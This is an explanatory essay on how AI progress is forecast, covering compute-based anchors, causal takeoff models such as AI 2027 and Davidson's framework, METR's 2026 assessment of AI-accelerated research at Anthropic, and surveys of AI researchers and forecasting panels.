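Forecasters can sometimes solve this problem by measuring partial progress. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 95% per step, 60% of the time. Measuring the individual steps would show steady improvement even when the overall score seems to jump from nothing. This method works only if the forecaster knows what the steps are, which is doubtful for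 something like original scientific research.

Erdil proposes starting from the human brain instead, because it shows that a physical system can do these tasks. Part of the argument estimates how much computation it will take to find a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, by Erdil's estimate, while AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil treats every power of ten in between as equally likely to be the amount needed. If developers' total rises a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil then argues that the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

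This calculation can be made even when current AI cannot do the task, but it replaces a trend with assumptions that are much harder to test. Nobody knows whether each power of ten is equally likely, and there are no past cases on which to backtest the method. It is useful mainly as a reason not to treat a score of zero as evidence that a task is decades away.

### What limits on power, chips, data and money can show

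A trend can't continue if it needs more of something than anyone can supply. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, for example, reached a yearly rate of about $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing about fourfold a year. Four more years of such growth would take it to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of current US output, so the growth will almost certainly slow before then.

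Electricity and chips set limits that forecasters can calculate. Suppose a data centre draws one gigawatt and performs 3 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, counting the energy used for cooling. It can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which is the upper limit for a training run of that length in that building. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so the maximum supply over the next two or three years is easier to estimate than the demand.

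These limits apply to compute, and capability could keep improving after compute reached them because methods also improve. The building in this example could carry out 26 training runs of 10²⁶ operations in those 100 days, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed less than that. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and methods improving sixfold, progress would continue at a little over half its former pace after compute stopped growing, or more slowly if researchers ran short of compute for experiments.

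It is even harder to predict when a shortage of data would slow progress. Human writing is finite, so models that learn mainly by predicting text will eventually run short of new material. But people learn to reason from far less text than a language model uses, so human-level ability cannot require more text. Developers can also rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with checkable results rather than more human writing.

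Limits on the supply of chips may be more useful for forecasting how widely AI can be deployed than how capable it will become. If a system needs ten chips to do one employee's work, ten million chips can do the work of at most a million employees, however capable the system is.

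## Do models that include AI speeding up its own research forecast better?

A trend line can't show what happens when one of its causes changes. One cause of AI progress may be changing now, because AI companies use their own systems to do research. Some forecasters therefore build *causal models*, which treat computing power, research labour and algorithms as separate quantities and calculate how each affects the others. A causal model can include a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But forecasters have to put a number on each cause they add, and often nobody has measured it.

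### Biological anchors

Many of these models build on Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy that did not model AI speeding up its own research. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, then forecast when a developer could afford that much.

She based the compute requirement on biology. Her lowest starting point was the computation a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations at perhaps 10¹⁵ a second. The highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain.

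She estimated what developers could afford by assuming that spending on a single training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US output. She also assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Overall, she estimated a 50% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by about 2052.

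Cotra's forecast of raw compute was good. Her assumptions imply a largest training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and Epoch AI put Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released that year, at about 5 × 10²⁶. But she badly underestimated algorithms, if the estimates by Ho and colleagues are anywhere near right. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³³ operations with 2025 methods, which is 21 doublings more than her figure for 2025:

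| Algorithms halve the requirement every | Total doublings a year | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (the middle of Cotra's range) | 1.3 | 2041 |
| 8 months (the 2024 estimate) | 2.4 | 2034 |
| 4.6 months (a sixfold gain each year) | 3.5 | 2031 |

The error made her dates too late, by a decade in this example. The correction is rough, because the newer figures measure how efficiently models learn to predict text or pass benchmarks, and may not apply to a system nobody has built.

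In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she now thought her earlier forecast had required a more capable AI than necessary. She thought that an AI able to automate AI research might be enough to bring about the remaining advances. Such a system could be much less capable than a digital replacement for every kind of worker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the figure for one is almost no help in estimating the other. Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky also argued that researchers would find new methods that need far less compute, so an estimate based on known methods would come out too late.

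He was right about which input was weakest and about the direction of the error. He leaned towards a date before 2050 but declined to give probabilities, so nobody can score his alternative. Cotra wrote down each of her assumptions, so others can replace the one that failed and keep the rest.

### Automation one task at a time

Tom Davidson added the feedback loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI gradually becomes able to do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in AI research as effective compute grows. Automated research then raises effective compute faster, and investors spend more on training as AI becomes more useful.

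A simplified case shows why this produces a late acceleration. Suppose research consists of many equally large tasks, all necessary, and AI does some of them instantly while people concentrate on the rest. If AI does 20% of the tasks, research goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, at 80% five times, and at 95% twenty times. A trend line fitted while AI was doing the first 20% of the tasks would show almost nothing unusual.

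Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. That estimate depends heavily on how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs. He guessed about 10,000 times as much, but nobody had observed either kind of AI.

### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Introducing AI 2027* put the scenario's speed at roughly the 80th percentile, with slower progress more likely. Eli Lifland and others had built a separate model to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, and one version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon.

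That version gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal objected that the shape of this curve largely determined the forecast. On this curve, an AI with a 15-minute horizon would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 28 months, and an AI with a one-second horizon, 900 times shorter, would reach it in 39. If every doubling took 4.5 months, they would take 42 and 86 months.

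METR's record then contained about a dozen leading models, and titotal showed that the accelerating curve, extended backwards, did not fit them well. Lifland and his colleagues accepted some errors and corrected the model, but defended the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI that can do everything people can do has no limit on the length of the tasks it can complete, so its horizon is infinite, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity.

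Their argument supports a bend at some point, but not a 10% reduction in the doubling time with every doubling starting in 2025. The doubling time has since fallen from seven months to less than four, which fits both their curve and a switch from one straight line to a steeper one. On the narrower question of what the data could establish in 2025, titotal was right.

Sarma and colleagues want permanent institutions, independent of the AI companies, to test influential models in this way and compare their predictions with what happens. So far, volunteers like titotal have done much of this work.

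The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025. It first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when AI will match researchers' judgement about which experiments to run (which the team calls research taste), and finally how fast progress will go once AI does all the research. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. The team said this was mostly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation, an expectation that looked mistaken within a year.

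### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, which has no stake in either model, tried to measure the speed-up directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

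METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

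That interval does not account for uncertainty from the analyst's choices. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower result could arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Including unreleased models makes it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

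METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. AI's effect on the pace of progress depends on both its share of the acceleration and the size of the speed-up. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

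| Measured speed-up | If AI caused half of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Whether the result was surprising depends on these differences. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The top row is close to that range, and Tadepalli estimated the AI share at below half, which would put even the middle row under 1.45.

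Outsiders can't settle which row is correct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

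METR took no payment for the work and was free to state its main conclusions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These are decent reasons to trust METR's judgement, but outsiders cannot reproduce it.

The finding also does not show that AI research as a whole is going twice as fast, because the evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found that the earlier acceleration, around the time of the first reasoning models, was also concentrated in programming and mathematics. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant because METR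 found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

METR's result bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

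### How one team's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times. In the table, the *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The *Superhuman AI Researcher* is a harder milestone, reached when the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

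| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

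AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first move back towards earlier dates. METR had released its new task suite, and new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

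A rough calculation shows how much each change mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. Reaching three working years would take 12.3 doublings, or until October 2031 at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year would take 10.7 doublings, or until September 2029 at 4 months each. At least six of the 25 months saved come from lowering the threshold, and where to set it is a matter of opinion. The rest come from the faster doubling time, for which there was good evidence. Kokotajlo's actual median was more than a year earlier than September 2029 because his model also includes an upward bend and the feedback loop.

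By August the team preferred a different measure, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) instead uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and expected full automation at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

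The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April survey, which would move the date to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's lower limit, taken from an experiment by METR, was 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

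Kokotajlo was reassured that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date. I would find this agreement more reassuring if different people had chosen the inputs.

 They all came from one small team, which acknowledged that it might have leaned towards its existing views without realising it.

METR's findings then pointed to a much larger speed-up than the model had forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. Everyone on the team now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35%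 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

The team got new dates from the old model by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. Those gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This procedure is shaky because it relies on rare, extreme simulations from a model that has just failed. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028, but they are not independent confirmation, since most use METR's findings or Anthropic's own data about its research.

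A rational forecaster's revisions can change direction, because a forecaster who could predict which way the next revision would go should already have made it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test for whether revisions are too large. For a yes-or-no question, uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, and a rational forecaster's squared changes in p should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty. Suppose someone's probability of some milestone by 2028 goes from 50% to 30%, then 60%, then 80%. The squared changes add up to 0.17, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. One such series could be chance, but a forecaster who regularly produced them would be overreacting.

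Nobody can apply this test properly to the table, because the milestones changed. Most of the team's revisions followed real news, and the 2026 revisions followed news that any sensible forecaster would have taken seriously. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also checked the team's scenario against events and at first found progress at about 65% of its pace. This is good practice, but the size of the revisions and the miss in November show that the data constrained the model only loosely. More data may not fix that quickly. When a reader asked whether a year of new evidence should narrow the forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the forecast could also widen.

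Simple trends did about as well over the same period, since METR's November results roughly matched the doubling times it had calculated in January. However, the causal model also made a testable prediction about how much AI would speed up research, which no trend in time horizons could have done.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

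Cotra's calculation treats progress as growth in effective compute. She assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms must account for all the extra progress. To double total progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

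She then assumes that finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments in equal measure:

algorithmic progress = labour⁰·⁵ × experiment compute⁰·⁵

If compute for experiments has not grown unusually fast, labour must rise by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months it takes more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates a factor of about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

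A factor of 10 here means that each researcher does in one day what would otherwise take ten. This is different from having ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way.

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. This table leaves out the last step and assumes that algorithms used to supply 60% of progress. It gives the increase in labour for different speed-ups due to AI and different exponents on labour:

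| Speed-up due to AI | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 13 |
| 2.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 26 |

The assumption about experiments is the most doubtful. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli attributes much of it to growth in research compute. If experiment compute did grow unusually fast, a smaller increase in labour would explain the acceleration. The calculation also treats equal gains on the capabilities index as equal proportional gains in effective compute, a convention nobody has verified at this level of capability.

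Cotra notes that her figure matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12. Such reports have been unreliable, so this is modest support at best. She also notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, but the labour calculation does not establish that it will compound.

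### Shorter timelines or a self-sustaining explosion?

AI could soon take over AI research without causing runaway progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. The findings made him only moderately more inclined to expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation even if the supply of compute stays fixed.

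If AI does all the research and no new chips arrive, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips do research twice as fast. If the next doubling then takes 1.5 times as much work as the last one, it will take 75% as long, and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much work, it will take 50% longer, and progress will slow down. A doubling of research speed in 2026 is compatible with either outcome.

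Davidson breaks the loop into three links. He now sees a much stronger link from better AI to more research labour, because a moderate gain in capability came with a large gain in labour. The link from labour to total research effort also looks stronger to him, because progress roughly doubled without running into a shortage of compute for experiments. This is evidence against the prediction by some economists that such a shortage would cancel most of the benefit, though a shortage could still appear later. Research could also slow if training runs stopped growing, because some algorithms may work only at larger scales.

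His view of the last link, from research effort to better AI, changed only a little. Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a time. This suggests that a given amount of effort can achieve more than he had thought. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should revise their view of this link more, because they need another explanation for the faster progress.

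Davidson is unsure whether an explosion will happen, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without one. Anthropic's data can't yet isolate the effect of AI speeding up its own research, because the company's compute has also been growing about fourfold a year. A better test would be a period in which a company's research compute stayed flat while its AI systems kept improving.

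## What do surveys of experts measure?

Causal models of AI progress contain numbers that nobody has measured, so their builders have to estimate them by judgement. A survey skips the model and asks many people for a forecast directly. AI researchers are the obvious people to ask, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### The survey of AI authors

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, to limit how much people's opinions affected whether they took part. It offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

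Each person got a random selection of the questions, which left 1,714 usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labour. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, they treated an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
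| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from four more venues in 2023, but those from the original two gave almost the same answers as the rest, so opinion had in fact changed. The median for full automation was less stable, moving 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while AI was improving quickly, and then 48 years earlier in 2023. Part of that swing may be noise, since only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

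AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of a 2024 survey and describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". The 2047 median from the 2023 survey is therefore probably out of date, even as a record of what researchers believe.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour was 69 years in the 2023 survey, and earlier surveys found it too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) first reported the gap, which was 77 years in the 2016 survey. It was 104 years in the 2022 survey.

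The two questions were introduced differently. Before answering the full automation question, the people who got it had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. People who got the HLMI question saw only the phrase "every task", which is easy to read as "nearly every task" if no exception comes to mind.

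This would explain the direction of the gap, though nobody has shown that it explains the size. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which may also have made those answers earlier. Researchers could test the first explanation by asking half of the HLMI group about the last occupation before HLMI. If that half gave HLMI dates closer to 2116, the 2047 figure would look more like a forecast of machines that can do most work than of machines that can do all of it.

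Articles that give a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for HLMI, and one also gave the date for full automation.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities and asked for the number of years until HLMI was that likely. They gave the other half three periods and asked how likely HLMI was within each. These are the median answers, from Adamczewski's tabulation:

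| Chance of HLMI (given) | Years (median answer) | Years (given) | Chance of HLMI (median answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 50% |

Respondents got one of the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs. Yet the typical person asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical person asked for a probability gave it 30%. After curve-fitting, the 50% point was 2040 (17 years away) for those asked for a year and 2057 (34 years away) for those asked for a probability. The published median of 2047 combines both groups' answers, and would have been about seven years earlier or ten years later if everyone had got the same version.

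One likely reason is that the wording of each version suggests an answer. Someone asked for the year when HLMI will be 90% likely has to accept that there is such a year or take the unusual step of writing "never". Someone asked how likely HLMI is within three given periods can answer 0%, 5% and 20% without saying when it will come. Few people have a full probability curve in their heads, so most respondents probably make up their answers on the spot, using the numbers in the question.

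### From thousands of answers to one date

The result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. If three people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Opinion about full automation is similarly split. In Adamczewski's analysis, a large group of researchers thought it almost impossible by 2100 and another large group thought it almost certain, so few of them held the average view.

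Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and full automation answers, because he thinks they concern the same event, and used medians instead of means. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is not at all confident that medians are better than means here. Even so, the same survey can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on choices about which reasonable analysts disagree.

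He also shows that individuals disagreed widely, with the middle half of the researchers giving probabilities between 1% and 60% for automation by 2048. The band around the curve on the published chart is narrow because Grace and colleagues surveyed enough people to estimate the average precisely, not because those people agreed. Researchers may underestimate the disagreement, since 44% of those asked thought their own view of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

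The survey measures what AI researchers thought in October 2023. It is good evidence that many of them took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within a few decades, and that their expectations had moved earlier. It is evidence about when human-level AI will arrive only to the extent that their opinions are accurate, and opinions that shift by decades with the wording of the question can't be very accurate. The average of many poor guesses can be accurate because errors that differ from person to person cancel out. But AI researchers read the same papers and all saw the launch of ChatGPT, so they may share errors that a larger sample would not reduce.

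### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

An early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, from 2012 and 2013, had a selection problem. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Another 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and this group was the most likely to reply. People who work on AGI tend to expect it sooner, as Armstrong's regrouping of old predictions showed.

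Grace and colleagues did much better. They looked up random samples of people who had and had not replied. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were less likely to reply. Most of the traits they compared had no detectable connection with when people expected HLMI. The main exception was having a first degree from Asia. Researchers who had one expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but they were only slightly under-represented.

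These checks cover only what an outsider can look up, such as job titles and citation counts. Suppose the 15% who replied gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average, and the 85% who did not reply would have said 30%. The average across both groups would be 33%, and the checks might not reveal the difference. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, which is some reassurance that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. But it also means that most of the answers came from people who had given the question less thought than that.

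Employees of AI companies have seen unreleased models, which should help them forecast, but they may also own shares that gain value when investors expect AGI soon. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, allows a rough check on whether their forecasts differ from those of other experts, because it includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. In the first three rounds, the institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32 (7.8%), compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce.

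So working in the industry does not seem to change people's forecasts much. This is weaker evidence about the leading companies, because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at one of them. The heads of those companies have predicted faster progress than the panel did. In January 2025, for instance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

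### Asking how far a field has come

The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability over the past 20 years, which they ought to know better than the date of HLMI. Typical answers were 5% to 10%. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. One calculation from his informal survey gave 372 years.

The straight-line projection assumes constant research effort, but the compute available for AI research had grown about a thousandfold in those 20 years. If each further 5% needs another thousandfold increase, 372 years of progress would need about 18.6 such increases, or 10⁵⁶ times as much compute. A more careful calculation gives 10⁵³ times as much, and a largest training run of about 10⁷⁶ operations. By comparison, Erdil's upper estimate for the whole of evolution, which produced human intelligence, was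 10⁴⁵ operations. Someone who thinks AI is limited by ideas rather than compute could dispute this argument, but would still have to explain why the number of researchers should stop growing.

The researchers' sense of how far they had come is probably the weak point. Savings that start at $1 and double every year reach $1,024 in ten years. After seven years they are only $128, an eighth of the total, and someone who assumed linear growth would expect to need 56 years in all. If AI progress depends on inputs that grow exponentially, researchers will likewise feel that their field has hardly moved until shortly before it reaches its goal.

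When Grace and colleagues included a similar question in 2023, the median projection was 19 years. If anything, that should be too long, since 60% of respondents thought progress in their area was faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% thought it was faster in the first half. But the typical respondent had worked in the area for just five years, and nobody knows how many subfields must reach human level before machines can do every task. The same questionnaire produced estimates of 19 years by projection, 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for full automation.

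### A panel that answers repeatedly

LEAP began in June 2025 with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panel members spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as the AI authors spent on theirs.

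The institute can ask the same people the same question again, which lets it separate changes in opinion from changes in the sample. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among members who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts were modest, with about three-quarters of people staying within one level of their first answer.

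The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster gave the same 80% chance as the experts that the panel would judge AGI to exist before 2100. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, or 20% without that assumption.

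A footnote to the announcement describes AGI a little differently from the main text. It requires AI to outperform the best humans, not just the 90th percentile, at the vast majority of non-physical work, and it sets no price limit. Given how much wording affected the AI authors' forecasts, a difference like this could shift a forecast by several years.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

Because the question includes the phrase "in the panel's opinion", members forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than forecasting AGI directly. The institute uses rules like this so that it can score its forecasters. A vote gives a definite answer even if people are still arguing about whether AGI has arrived long after it has. It also lets a member with eccentric views say what colleagues are likely to conclude.

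The drawback is that each answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. A member who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045. And the institute has planned its surveys only until 2028, so members have to imagine how a panel that may no longer exist would vote.

An early LEAP report misreported the answers to a question of this kind. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, when it was a forecast of the scenario's share of the vote. The blogger titotal, who credits another reader with noticing the problem first, explained why the two can differ greatly.

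Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 15% will choose it if progress is not. If the expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", that implies only a 12% chance of rapid progress, because 0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15% is about 23%. With other assumptions about the panel, the same 23% could imply a different probability.

The institute corrected the wording of its report but could not correct the answers, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question. The 23% is probably a mix, in unknown proportions, of forecasts of votes and probabilities of rapid progress. The mistake affected one question out of 18, and the 2026 question about AGI did ask for a probability. titotal proposes asking people directly what they believe and adding a separate question about the panel for scoring, which seems right.

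### Metaculus and prediction markets

Survey respondents lose nothing by being careless, whereas Metaculus members earn points for accuracy and can revise a forecast at any time. In a prediction market, people trade contracts for money. If a contract pays $1 when some event happens and costs 40 cents, the price implies a 40% chance of the event, and anyone who knows better can profit by trading until the price is right. Both systems reward people for reading the exact wording, reacting quickly to news and avoiding questions they know nothing about.

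Grace and colleagues note that Metaculus's median date for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe a longer decline in the expected wait on such questions, from 50 years to five. Such a large shift in one direction could mean that the news kept surprising forecasters or that they were slow to take it in. One series of forecasts is not enough to tell which.

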